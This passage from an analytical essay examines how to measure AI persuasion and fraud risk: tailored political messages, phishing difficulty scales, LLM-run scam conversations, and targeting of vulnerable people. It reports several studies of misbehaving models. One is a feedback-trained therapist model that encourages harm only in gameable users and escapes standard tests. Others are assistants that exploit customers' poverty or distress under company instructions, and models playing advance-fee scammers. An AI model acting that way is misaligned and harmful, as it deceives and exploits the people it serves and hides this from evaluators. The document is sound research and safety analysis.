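| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| All four, weighted by precision | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

Tailored messages did 1.4 points worse than generic ones overall, and the difference could have been chance. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval of about −3.6 to 0.8 points, so if tailoring helped at all on these issues, it probably added less than a point to an effect of about six. Each extra fact about the reader added 0.13 points, also indistinguishable from zero. The tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 and over more than younger people, but this was one of several subgroup comparisons.

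Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best argument for a policy may be the same for everyone. GPT-4 may have been wrong about what people in a given group believe. Or its training may have taught it one typical view for each group, so that a message for a 50-year-old Baptist electrician came out as a stereotype. The tailoring was also hard to notice, as participants who got a tailored message were only about four points more likely to say it would appeal most to someone somewhat similar to them.

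Other large experiments have mostly had similar results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) reports that AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no evidence that microtargeting did better than a single generic message. Personal data also added little to persuasion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* and little to Shen and colleagues' forecasts of belief change.

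The result most often cited on the other side comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), in which participants debated online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal data about its opponent, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing more were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people. But this figure compares a model that had personal data with humans who didn't, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. That would require comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it.

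*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) provides little evidence on personalisation. It pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people, though results varied much more between studies than chance would explain. Its search ended in May 2025, before the experiments in which newer models were more persuasive than debaters and canvassers. It included only studies that directly compared models with human persuaders, which excluded experiments like Hackenburg and Margetts'. Of the seven, only Salvi and colleagues' study tested personalisation, with 300 people in the relevant comparison.

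Hölbling and colleagues also looked for features of the studies that might explain why some found larger effects than others. The language model, the subject and the choice between a single message and a conversation each made no significant difference on their own. Together, they explained 82% of the variation between studies. But Hölbling and colleagues warn that a statistical model with five predictors can fit twelve data points well even if the patterns it fits aren't real. Their model also implies that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4, other things being equal, which is hard to believe. The meta-analysis therefore gives some reason to think that circumstances matter, but provides almost no evidence about tailoring.

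### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare the tailored message with. In Hackenburg and Margetts' data, tailored messages did 1.7 points better than falsely tailored ones and slightly worse than a generic message, although neither difference was statistically significant. The generic message clearly beat the falsely tailored one. The gap between a matched and a mismatched message therefore includes the persuasion lost through the mismatch as well as any gained through the match. Matz and colleagues compared matched with mismatched adverts in their first two campaigns. Only the third used an ordinary advert as the baseline, and it produced the smallest gain.

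*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), a study of appeals for donations, found the same pattern. Messages aimed at the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both of its experiments, but messages aimed at the right kind of person raised more money than generic ones in only one. The paper's explanation is that the people who wrote the human appeals in that experiment addressed their own demographic group, while those in the other had the harder task of writing for several groups.

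If that is right, tailoring depends on how much the writer knows about the reader. Age, religion and party are convenient for researchers to collect, but they are rather weak predictors of which argument will convince someone. Tappin and colleagues had better information because they knew how similar people had responded to the same messages. A model working from a list of ten facts about the reader doesn't have that data, so its choice of argument is a guess.

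The format matters too, though it isn't clear how. Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that tailoring might help more in a conversation than in a single message. But it might help less, since a chatbot can respond to whatever the person types even without a profile of them.

Finally, some studies report odds and others report percentage points, and the two can give very different impressions. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the chance is *p₀* without tailoring, and tailoring multiplies the odds by OR, the new chance is

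p₁ = (OR × p₀) / (1 − p₀ + OR × p₀)

In the 2017 beauty campaign, the 1,553,488 women who saw mismatched adverts made 152 purchases, a rate (*p₀*) of 0.0098%. An odds ratio of 1.54 raises that rate to 0.0151% (*p₁*), a gain of 0.0053 percentage points, or about five extra purchases for every 100,000 women. If the rate with mismatched adverts had been 50%, the same odds ratio would have raised it to 60.6%, a gain about 2,000 times as large.

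Salvi and colleagues' figure is closer to the second case. If half the people who debated a human ended up above some level of agreement, 81.2% higher odds would put 64% of those who debated GPT-4 above it, a gain of 14 percentage points. That is a substantial effect, but it can't be compared directly with Hackenburg and Margetts' averages on an opinion scale because the units differ.

A small gain in percentage points can still mean a lot of harm when messages are sent in bulk. About five more victims per 100,000 would hardly matter to a fraudster who writes to people one at a time, but one who could send ten million messages for almost nothing would gain about 530 victims.

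The evidence on political opinions is fairly favorable to message scores. Tailoring to demographic facts seems to add a point or less, so a panel that reads generic messages won't be far wrong about the average effect of tailored ones. In phishing, fit usually means something other than demographic tailoring.

### Phishing and the recipient's job

Phishing uses deceptive emails to get people to click on a harmful link, open an infected file or hand over a password. Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails for training and count the clicks. A low click rate is hard for managers to interpret, since it may mean that the staff are careful or that the email was easy to spot.

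In *A Phish Scale* (2019), Steves, Greene and Theofanos of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a way to rate the difficulty of such emails. The rater first counts every instance of a cue, which is a feature of the message that could give it away or draw the reader in. The 23 kinds of cue include spelling mistakes, odd sender addresses, missing logos, threats and limited-time offers. The rater next judges premise alignment, which is how well the email's story fits the recipients' work and expectations. The rater then uses a table to convert the cue count and premise alignment into a difficulty rating.

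| Cues in the email | High alignment | Medium alignment | Low alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few (1–8) | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some (9–14) | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| Many (15 or more) | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

The cue count is a message score, whereas premise alignment is a fact about the message and its readers together.

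Earlier research at NIST pointed to the need for both, which Steves and colleagues illustrate with an email about an unpaid invoice. An employee whose job is to pay invoices tends to notice whatever makes the email look genuine and to overlook or discount what doesn't. A colleague who never handles invoices tends to notice the suspicious parts. The same cue, such as a request for prompt payment, may therefore lead the first employee to hurry and the second to delete the email.

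Steves and colleagues applied the scale to seven exercises at NIST. Five went to groups of about 70 people in a finance and administration unit. The other two, the e-card and security token emails, each went to about 5,000 staff.

| Simulated email | Cues | Alignment | Rating | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety notice from the director | 7 | High | Very difficult | 49.3% |
| Warning about forbidden websites | 14 | High | Very difficult | 43.8% |
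| Unpaid invoice | 8 | High | Very difficult | 20.5% |
| New voicemail | 11 | Medium | Moderately difficult | 11.6% |
| Order confirmation | 18 | Medium | Moderately difficult | 9.1% |
| Compromised security token | 12 | Medium | Moderately difficult | 8.7% |
| Valentine's e-card | 13 | Low | Moderately to least difficult | 11.0% |

(The paper's count for the director's email, 39 clicks from 73 people, would make the rate 53.4%, so one of the numbers must be a misprint.)

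The three emails with high alignment got the three highest click rates. The cue count alone would have predicted click rates much less accurately. The warning about forbidden websites had 14 cues, more than five of the other emails had, yet over two-fifths of its recipients clicked. One more cue would have moved it into the "many" category and lowered its difficulty rating to moderately difficult.

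Seven emails are limited evidence. Steves and colleagues also used these same click rates to decide where "few" cues ended and "some" began, and they assigned the alignment categories themselves. The table therefore shows that the scale can describe data they already had, but doesn't test whether it can predict new data. The emails also differed in many other ways. For example, the warning about websites threatened disciplinary action, so people may have clicked because they feared for their jobs, whether or not the story fitted their work.

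Clicking a link also doesn't always lead to a loss. The security token email led to a page that asked for login details, and only 107 of the 439 people who clicked entered anything. Those 107 people were about 2% of everyone who received the email.

NIST has since made the alignment judgement more systematic. Dawkins and Jacobs explain in *The NIST Phish Scale* that the rater now scores five elements from 0 to 8. Four of them make people more likely to click: resembling a workplace process, being relevant to the recipients' work, matching other events, and making people worry about the consequences of not responding. The rater adds these scores together and subtracts the fifth, which covers recent training or warnings about that kind of email. A total of 10 or less counts as weak alignment and 18 or more as strong.

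Dawkins and Jacobs also show that rating one email for a whole organisation can be misleading. In their example, an email with little relevance to the workforce overall is rated moderately difficult. When it is rated separately for each type of job, it is very difficult for one group of employees and among the least difficult for another. The organisation-wide rating describes neither group, which is the same weakness a panel average has.

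Evidence from other workplaces is thin. In *How to Scale a Phish* (2023), Dawkins and Jacobs asked trainers at a range of organisations to each rate the detection difficulty of one phishing email before sending it. Only five completed the study. Those with fewer than 5,000 recipients said the click rate matched the rating, while those with 10,000 or more gave mixed answers. Two of the larger exercises used emails rated very difficult to detect. One trainer considered the resulting click rate of 3.40% a mismatch, and the other considered 7.43% a match.

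That second verdict looks generous, because in 2019 Steves and colleagues had expected very difficult emails to get click rates above 20%, and no exercise in the later study got more than 8%. The scale might still rank emails correctly within one organisation, where staff have had the same training, but the study couldn't test that because each trainer rated only one email. The trainers also had the most trouble with the alignment part, which is a problem because that part distinguishes the scale from a count of cues.

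If premise alignment matters as much as the NIST data suggest, message scores may not even rank messages correctly. Steves and colleagues give the example of a finance department, where an email about a late payment fits the department's work but a call for papers on biotechnology research doesn't. The reverse would presumably be true in a biology laboratory. Nobody seems to have tested this by randomly assigning the two emails to people in both settings, but if the email that fits is more persuasive in each, no single ranking can be right for both audiences.

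The scale doesn't distinguish tailoring a message from selecting who receives it. An attacker can make an invoice email fit its recipient by rewriting it for someone in accounts, or by sending it unchanged to only the accounts department. The rater would record high alignment in both cases.

### Spear phishing with language models

Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person. Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether AI could do it without human help. Their system gathered public information about each target and wrote an email based on it. Of the recipients, 54% clicked the link. Emails by human experts had the same click rate, and AI emails with some human input reached 56%. In a control group that received arbitrary phishing emails, the rate was 12%.

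With 101 participants in four groups, the gap between 54% and 12% is too large to plausibly be due to chance. But the two kinds of email differed in quality as well as in fit. No group received a well-written generic email from the same model, the comparison in which the advantage of tailoring disappeared in Hackenburg and Margetts' study. The experiment is good evidence that AI can match human experts at this kind of fraud, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from knowing the target.

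A much larger workplace study suggests that an email can fit its readers very well without any personal data. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of the hospital system UC San Diego Health. Training, the study's main subject, lowered the failure rate by only 1.7%, and the choice of lure made far more difference. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one that appeared to announce a change to the hospital's vacation policy.

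The lures differed in more than fit. For example, staff may have heard many warnings about password emails. Still, nearly everyone with a job cares about their time off, so the vacation email could suit thousands of people without being tailored to each one. It would mean very little to a panel of survey-takers who had never worked at the hospital. Testers could instead recruit employees and send the email to their work accounts, as Ho and colleagues did, but they would first have to decide which organization's employees to test.

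## Who is reached and who is selected

Persuasion experiments pay participants to read or listen, but outside them a persuader has to get people's attention first. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, accepts that chatbots can change minds but considers it harder to reach people. He expects this difficulty to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. This means that R, the chance of reaching someone, could be so low that expected harm is small even when Y is large.

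### What a conversation costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks*, tried to estimate how much it costs to get people's attention. They began with two survey experiments on 10,417 people, in which conversations with Claude changed opinions about as much as campaign videos did. In the first experiment, both raised support for cheaper college tuition for immigrants without legal status by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later. They then tried to get people to talk to a chatbot and compared the cost with that of YouTube video adverts.

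| How people got the message | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through an advert on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| Video advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper, but it would be hard to use on a large scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering a dollar, only 73 typed two or more messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 votes. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the US, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes.

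Even the lower price depends on two assumptions that favor the chatbot. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive on YouTube, where nobody has told viewers to pay attention. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. They also assumed that the chatbot's whole effect would survive. With the median answer, a video advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot would cost roughly seven to ten times as much. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions and add that the people they recruited through Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta.

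Models have improved since then, and the leading ones outperformed campaign adverts in Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments. But a model twice as persuasive would only halve the cost per voter, and it would still get 73 conversations from 8,253 views.

### People who are already talking

This argument applies well to persuaders who have to find an audience, such as a political campaign or a foreign propaganda office, but poorly to assistants and companion apps, whose users start the conversation themselves and continue it without being paid. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025.

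Some of them also bring problems that they would hesitate to tell a stranger. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) says language models are becoming a primary source of advice for vulnerable people who struggle to get professional help. It reports that several models were consistently less safe for highly vulnerable users across several subjects, and that assessing the average user didn't reveal this. The paper says its tests had limited realism, so the size of the gap in ordinary use is uncertain.

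A sceptic can reasonably answer that most of these conversations are with an assistant that has no reason to manipulate anyone. This shifts the uncertainty to A, the chance that the model attempts manipulation, which depends on how the developer trained the model and what the company using it has told it to do.

Low exposure can also mislead if the few people who respond are unusual. Fewer than one in a hundred viewers of the Meta advert held a conversation of any length, and they may have been ordinary people with an interest in politics. If the advert had offered companionship instead, the few who answered might have been much lonelier than the rest. Their number would still limit the total harm, but the average effect on the public would be a poor estimate of the effect on them. Fraudsters have good reason to want such an audience, as the romance-baiting syndicates showed by dropping unpromising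 contacts.

### Why a worse email can earn more

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains how a fraudster can select people without knowing anything about them beforehand. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked why scammers mention Nigeria when many people associate it with this fraud, which should make them less likely to reply. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% mentioned some other West African country.

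Herley's answer is that the scammer doesn't want as many replies as possible. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a correspondence that takes time, and most of the people who reply will become suspicious before they pay. Let N be the number of people who get the email and *d* the share who would eventually pay if pursued. The fraudster pursues a share *tp* of these future victims and a share *fp* of everyone else. Then

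Return = N × [ d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C ]

where G is the net profit from a victim and C is the cost of pursuing someone who never pays. If the fraudster pursued everybody, both shares would be 1, and the scheme would make money only if

d > C / (G + C)

When one person in a hundred would pay, the profit from each victim has to be more than 99 times the cost of each failure.

An invented example illustrates how an email's wording affects who replies. A fraudster emails a million people, of whom 100 would eventually pay. Each victim is worth $2,000, and each failed correspondence costs $20. A plausible email gets replies from 80 of the 100 and from 10,000 other people. An outlandish one gets replies from 50 of the 100 and from 500 other people.

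| | Plausible email | Outlandish email |
|---|---|---|
| Future victims who reply | 80 | 50 |
| Other people who reply | 10,000 | 500 |
| Income from victims | $160,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of failed correspondence | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit | −$40,000 | $90,000 |

The plausible email gets more replies from both kinds of people, but it loses money. A panel would correctly judge it more convincing. If the fraudster has time for only 550 conversations, however, a random 550 of the plausible email's 10,080 replies would yield about four victims, while the outlandish email would yield 50, so the message with the worse score would do more than ten times as much harm.

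A fraudster has to be more selective when potential victims are rarer. In one of Herley's examples, the fraudster can tell a potential victim from someone else nine times out of ten, and a success earns nine times what a failure costs. If one person in ten is a potential victim, the fraudster profits most by pursuing 82% of them. If only one in a hundred is, that share falls to 34%. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore leads to a 24-fold drop in actual victims, because most of the remaining potential victims are too expensive to find.

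Herley had no access to any scammer's accounts, and the catalogue of emails would look the same if scammers had copied one another's templates. Still, the model shows that a bad message *can* be more profitable than a good one when follow-up is expensive enough.

### When follow-up costs pennies

A language model can do the follow-up conversations. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, applied Herley's idea to chatbots. They pointed out that the labour of talking people into paying had always limited these scams, rather than the number of replies, and that one person with a laptop could now run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once. They expected subtler and more flexible scams to have a much larger pool of victims than the emails from a supposed prince had.

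That labour now costs very little. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten current models play a seller who offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance, a common scam on sites such as Facebook Marketplace. In each conversation, the same model also played the buyer, as one of four characters ranging from credulous to guarded. The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations. Running both sides cost $18.12 in all, or about 1.5 cents per conversation and 2.5 cents per payment.

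In Herley's condition, G + C is the amount the fraudster takes from each victim, and the smaller of the two fees in Squire's test was $35. At 1.5 cents per conversation, talking to everyone who replies is profitable if more than about one in 2,300 of them pays. If a person did the same work for a dollar per conversation, more than one in 35 would have to pay.

Cheap follow-up also reverses the result of the invented example. If follow-up cost 1.5 cents instead of $20, the plausible email would earn about $161,000 and the outlandish one about $101,000. The fraudster would switch to the plausible email, which would produce 80 victims instead of 50. This partly supports message scores, because a panel would now rank the two emails correctly. When a fraudster can afford to pursue everyone, R no longer depends on who looks promising, which removes one source of the covariance that a panel misses.

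Squire's payment rates are weak evidence of how people would behave, because the buyers were models whose instructions made them want the furniture and told them what would persuade them to pay. Squire warns against comparing them with humans. In conversations where the seller didn't refuse outright or break off to warn the buyer, three of the four characters paid between 87% and 92% of the time, while the guarded one, who wanted some way of tracing the seller, paid 21% of the time. The overall rate of 73% depends on Squire giving each character the same number of conversations, and a different mix of buyers would have changed it.

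The models' ranking also depended on the buyer. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 got paid in all 30 conversations with the credulous buyer and in none with the guarded one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got paid in 90% of its conversations with the credulous buyer and 63% with the guarded one. GPT-6.1 would therefore appear slightly more dangerous in a test on credulous buyers, while Kimi would appear far more dangerous in a test on guarded ones. No constant multiplier *k* fits both results. Each model also played its own buyer, so some of the difference may come from how easily it gives in rather than how well it sells. Squire suggests using one fixed buyer model in future tests.

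Other parts of a fraud remain expensive. Squire's test left out the accounts that must avoid removal by a website's moderators and the means of moving stolen money. Gressel and colleagues expect criminals who run romance-baiting scams to automate the early stages but keep people for the last one, when they take the victim's savings. That stage requires improvisation, close attention to the victim's emotions, fake investment platforms, and money laundering. The insiders the researchers interviewed thought it was too important to leave to a machine.

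If so, Herley's calculation still applies, but later in the scam, when a syndicate with cheap chatbots and a few expensive closers has to decide which conversations to pass on to the closers. Weeks of chat would sort targets as the outlandish email used to, and probably better, since a conversation reveals more about a person than a single reply does. A tester who scored only how persuasive the chat was would miss its role in sorting targets.

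Automation also makes it easier to choose whom to target. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) estimated that automating research on victims could make personalised phishing take almost as little time as sending everyone the same email. A fraudster with such tools has less need to select people, because failed attempts waste so little effort, but can also select them with very little effort. Which effect matters more will depend on what is still scarce, which for many frauds may be bank accounts.

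Flexible AI models could also remove a protection that the public has in Herley's analysis. People fall for different things, so a fraudster with one story can reach only those susceptible to it. Herley showed that splitting the same number of potential victims into 20 groups, each needing its own attack, could reduce the number of actual victims by a factor of 17. A persuader who could change the story to suit whoever replied would in effect merge the groups again. Nobody has measured how well current AI models do this, but the possibility is a reason to expect them to deceive more people than a human scammer's results would suggest.

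Herley proposed that defenders fill scammers' inboxes with fake victims, which lowers *d*. In one of the paper's examples, making real victims ten times rarer reduced the number found by a factor of 3,500. Volunteers used to play the fake victims by hand, and *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) considers having language models do it. Scammers now lose little from a wasted conversation itself, but a fake victim can learn which accounts they use to collect money, so they still have good reason to screen the people they talk to.

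### Models that learn whom to target

Herley thought that when victims are rare, a scammer needs a very good way of recognising them, but can learn to recognise them only by first finding many of them. A company with millions of users does not have this problem. If 2% of a million users are vulnerable in some way, the company has 20,000 examples, and a model trained on their reactions may learn to recognise them without anyone intending it.

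*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports producing this effect in simulation. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played its users and rated its replies, as real users do with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model towards replies the simulated users liked and away from those they disliked, then repeated the process with each new version until approval stopped rising.

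In one setting, the model acted as a therapist to people who were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. The researchers called users "gameable" if harmful replies could win their approval. When all users were gameable, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage the harmful behavior. It still learned to do this with gameable users when they made up only 2% of the total, and it gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

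Encouraging only the 2% earned the highest total score. Encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the 98%, and encouraging nobody would have lost the approval of the 2%. Training therefore made A depend on who the user was, and A was high exactly where Y was high.

Williams and colleagues then ran the trained models on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Even the models trained entirely on gameable users often scored no worse than before. The therapist model trained with 2% gameable users had scores indistinguishable from the original model's. The tests contained nothing that resembled the gameable users, so they did not trigger the harmful behavior.

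The obvious remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, even when they made up three-quarters of it, did little to stop the harmful therapy but improved the model's scores on the public tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In a ticket-booking setting, this filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead.

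All the users were simulated, and they were rather easy to tell apart. Their descriptions hinted that gameable users were gullible or over-reliant on the chatbot, while the others were independent. Williams and colleagues report that the model also learned to target users when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. But real users may give much weaker clues, and it is hard to say how many of them reward advice that hurts them. The experiment shows that approval ratings can produce this kind of targeting and that standard tests can miss it, but not that any model in use behaves this way.

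Developers train models on their users' ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes repeated retraining on new batches of user feedback as common practice, and cites a 2025 disclosure by OpenAI about sycophancy as a sign of the risks. In its experiments, a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to spread false information to everyone else. This failure differs from the targeted one, but it also shows that a few people's ratings can change a model noticeably.

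A more direct follow-up, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), studied how instructions, rather than training, affect the chat assistants that companies put on their websites. In its example, an airline passenger who says that money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without instructions from the airline, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the airline's hidden instructions told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the passenger's lack of money as the reason.

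The researchers tested 15 models on 540 such decisions. They first recorded which option each model preferred, then made the other option the company's goal, so that any shift towards it probably came from the instructions. They wrote two versions of each customer's message that differed by one sentence, which said, for instance, either that the customer was short of money or that money was no problem.

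Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option. Among the nine open models, the share of replies that did so rose from 14% with no goal to 54% with one. Twelve models used the customer's distress or lack of money to support the push. Across the open models combined, the goal increased this exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for poor customers than for financially comfortable ones. Whether customers had anyone to talk to made no difference. The models were less likely to exploit a customer's ignorance than a customer's knowledge.

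OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever pushed the company's option, so developers can evidently prevent this. For the other models, Jiang and colleagues' results are evidence that A varies with the customer's circumstances, as it did in the simulated therapy. But the researchers measured what the models wrote, not what any customer then did. Text scoring partly worked. A detector trained to recognise exploitative replies did so with 79% accuracy from the reply alone, while general-purpose models asked to judge the replies averaged 62% at best. The trained detector did worse on kinds of vulnerability that weren't in its training data.

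### Two models and one panel

Suppose that a company is choosing between two models. Model A gets 2% of people to comply with some harmful request, whoever they are. Model B gets 40% of a vulnerable 2% to comply, but only 0.5% of everyone else. Its average is

0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 1.29%

so on a panel that resembles the public, B looks about a third safer than A.

Now suppose someone using the models screens people with a method that selects 80% of the vulnerable and wrongly includes 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 people, it selects 160 who are vulnerable and 490 who aren't. Of these 650, A still gets 2%, or 13 people. B gets 64 of the vulnerable and two or three of the rest, about 10% of the group.

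| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Comply, out of 10,000 people | 200 | 129 |
| Comply, out of the 650 selected | 13 | 66 |
| Rate among those selected | 2% | 10.2% |

Which model is worse therefore depends on how it reaches people. If a model can talk to all 10,000 people at no cost, and every victim loses the same amount, A does more harm and the panel was right. If there is only enough time, money or access for 650 conversations, B does five times as much harm as A.

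A much less accurate screen would be enough. B does more harm than A once vulnerable people make up more than 3.8% of those it talks to, compared with 2% of the public. A screen that caught 80% of vulnerable people could wrongly include about two-fifths of everyone else and still pass that threshold. An advert offering companionship might also pass it without anyone selecting individuals. Even with no screening, B does more harm than A if vulnerable people lose about twice as much as others when they comply.

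A panel is also a poor way to discover that a model resembles B. A representative panel of 1,000 would include only about 20 vulnerable people. If eight of them complied, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 22% to 61%, even if the tester knew which 20 people to look at. A tester who saw only the totals would count about 13 people complying with B and 20 with A, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A representative panel would need 10,000 members to include 200 vulnerable people.

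The example is deliberately exaggerated. Model B is 80 times as effective with vulnerable people as with everyone else, and none of the experiments on people has found so large a difference. But those experiments mostly compared people by party, age or personality, which may not be the traits that make someone easy to defraud. The closest model to B so far is the AI therapist that Williams and colleagues trained, and its patients were simulated.

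The example also treats the vulnerable 2% as a fixed group. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's compliance changed with how a request was framed, most strongly with appeals to authority and emotion, and concluded that vulnerability isn't necessarily lasting. If that is right, a tester who identified the 20 vulnerable people on a panel might find a different 20 the following month. A screen based on lasting traits would also work less well than one that could detect how people felt that day.

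## When the message arrives and how the recipient feels

The idea that timing matters combines three claims. The same words may work better on a person when they are excited, angry or lonely than when they are calm. A model may be able to tell what state a person is in and use it. Repeated contact may build up an effect that no single message has. These claims need different evidence because any of them could be true while the others are false.

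If a person's state affects how a message works, then Y, the chance of yielding, varies from moment to moment. A panel average can still be accurate if messages arrive at random times, as a fraudster's emails might, because the panel may contain much the same mix of calm and upset people as the recipients. The average becomes misleading if messages tend to arrive when recipients are more likely than usual to yield. A persuader can cause this by choosing when to send messages, but a recipient can also cause it, for example by opening a companion app whenever they feel lonely.

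### Excitement, anger and misleading adverts

Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, used a rigged game to test the effect of a temporary emotional state. In the game, 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40 played for money by pressing a key while a star was on the screen. In the version designed to excite them, players lost a fairly large sum, such as $5, early in each round and then gradually won money to the sound of clapping and cash registers. The version designed to anger them began with a large win, followed by a run of small losses with boos and buzzers. A third group won or lost very little and heard no sounds.

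After each of eight rounds, players spent 30 seconds looking at an advert that the US Federal Trade Commission had designated misleading, such as one for a car product that supposedly saved a lot of fuel. They then rated how much they believed a specific claim about the product, and how likely they would be to buy it if it were available locally and cost didn't matter. All three groups saw the same eight adverts, so any difference between the groups had to come from the players or the game.

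These are the differences from the calm group on the seven-point scales, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Rating | Excited players | Angry players |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of buying | +0.49 (0.08 to 0.90) | +0.50 (0.09 to 0.91) |
| Belief in the advert's claim | +0.07 (−0.32 to 0.46) | +0.23 (−0.20 to 0.66) |

Excitement and anger each raised the wish to buy by half a point, which suggests that the effect comes from being worked up, whether the feeling is pleasant or not.

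But the figures come from only 139 of the 231 players. Kircanski and colleagues left out everyone whose feelings hadn't changed as intended, using a threshold they had set in advance. They were comparing people who got worked up over a rigged game with people who stayed calm during a dull one, and the two groups may have differed from the start. Someone who is easily excited by a few dollars may also be easily excited by a diet pill, whatever game they have just played. The effect was weaker when the researchers included everybody. They take this as a sign that arousal was the cause, since players who didn't become aroused didn't become keener to buy. But you'd expect the same result if the threshold had picked out excitable people. The players they kept and the players they dropped scored similarly on memory, vocabulary and attitude to financial risk, but none of those measures how easily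 a person gets excited.

The best laboratory evidence that a passing state matters may partly reflect a lasting trait. An evaluator would test the two differently, because they can recruit people who are easily excited, but to study the state they have to reach people who are already excited or excite them first.

### Did arousal affect only older people?

*Heightened Emotional States Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older Adults*, an earlier summary of the same experiment by Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues, reached a different conclusion about age. It reported that excitement and anger made older adults more willing to buy but had no significant effect on younger adults.

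The summary used only the first four rounds, when emotions were strongest, and tested each age group separately. The published paper used all eight rounds, tested whether the effect differed by age, and found no significant difference. In the paper's estimates, excitement raised the wish to buy by 0.55 points in older adults and 0.43 in younger ones, while anger raised it by 0.63 points in older adults and 0.35 in younger ones. Each combination of age and condition had only 20 to 26 people, so one group can easily reach statistical significance while another with a similar effect does not.

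The published analysis is the better guide, but it can't rule out a real age difference because the intervals around those comparisons extend most of a point in either direction. It does undermine the idea that a tester could account for emotional vulnerability by adding some pensioners to the panel.

According to both versions, aroused players, including the older ones, didn't find the adverts significantly more credible. Many text scores are based on how convincing a message seems, so a judge who rates an advert's plausibility could miss the effect of arousal, which increased the wish to buy but apparently didn't change belief. Using an angry panel wouldn't help either if the tester asked its members only what they believed. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the interval for angry players' belief includes a rise larger than the one in their wish to buy.

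If anger adds half a point to every advert's rating, a calm panel will still put the adverts in the right order, which is a good defence of message scores. Kircanski and colleagues averaged over the eight adverts, so their results don't show whether some gained more than others. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that some would if arousal makes it harder to concentrate, but the experiment didn't test that prediction.

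The source of the arousal also matters. Kircanski and colleagues cite undercover recordings of phone calls in which fraudsters talked up the prospect of wealth and claimed that supplies were limited. When a pitch creates the excitement, a panel that hears the whole pitch should get excited too, at least a little, and its score will include some of the effect. But the panel can't reproduce the grief or anger that a person already felt before the call.

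### Loneliness and depression among fraud victims

Most evidence from outside the laboratory compares different people rather than the same person at different times. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults* (Shang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 21 studies, several of which linked susceptibility to depression, loneliness or low wellbeing. In one study of 639 older adults without dementia, those with lower wellbeing tended to report greater susceptibility to persuasion on a questionnaire.

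These links are only correlations. Being defrauded can make people depressed, anxious and ashamed, so low mood may be a result of fraud as well as a cause. Declining memory or poor health could lead to both. A high score on a questionnaire also doesn't mean that someone has lost money.

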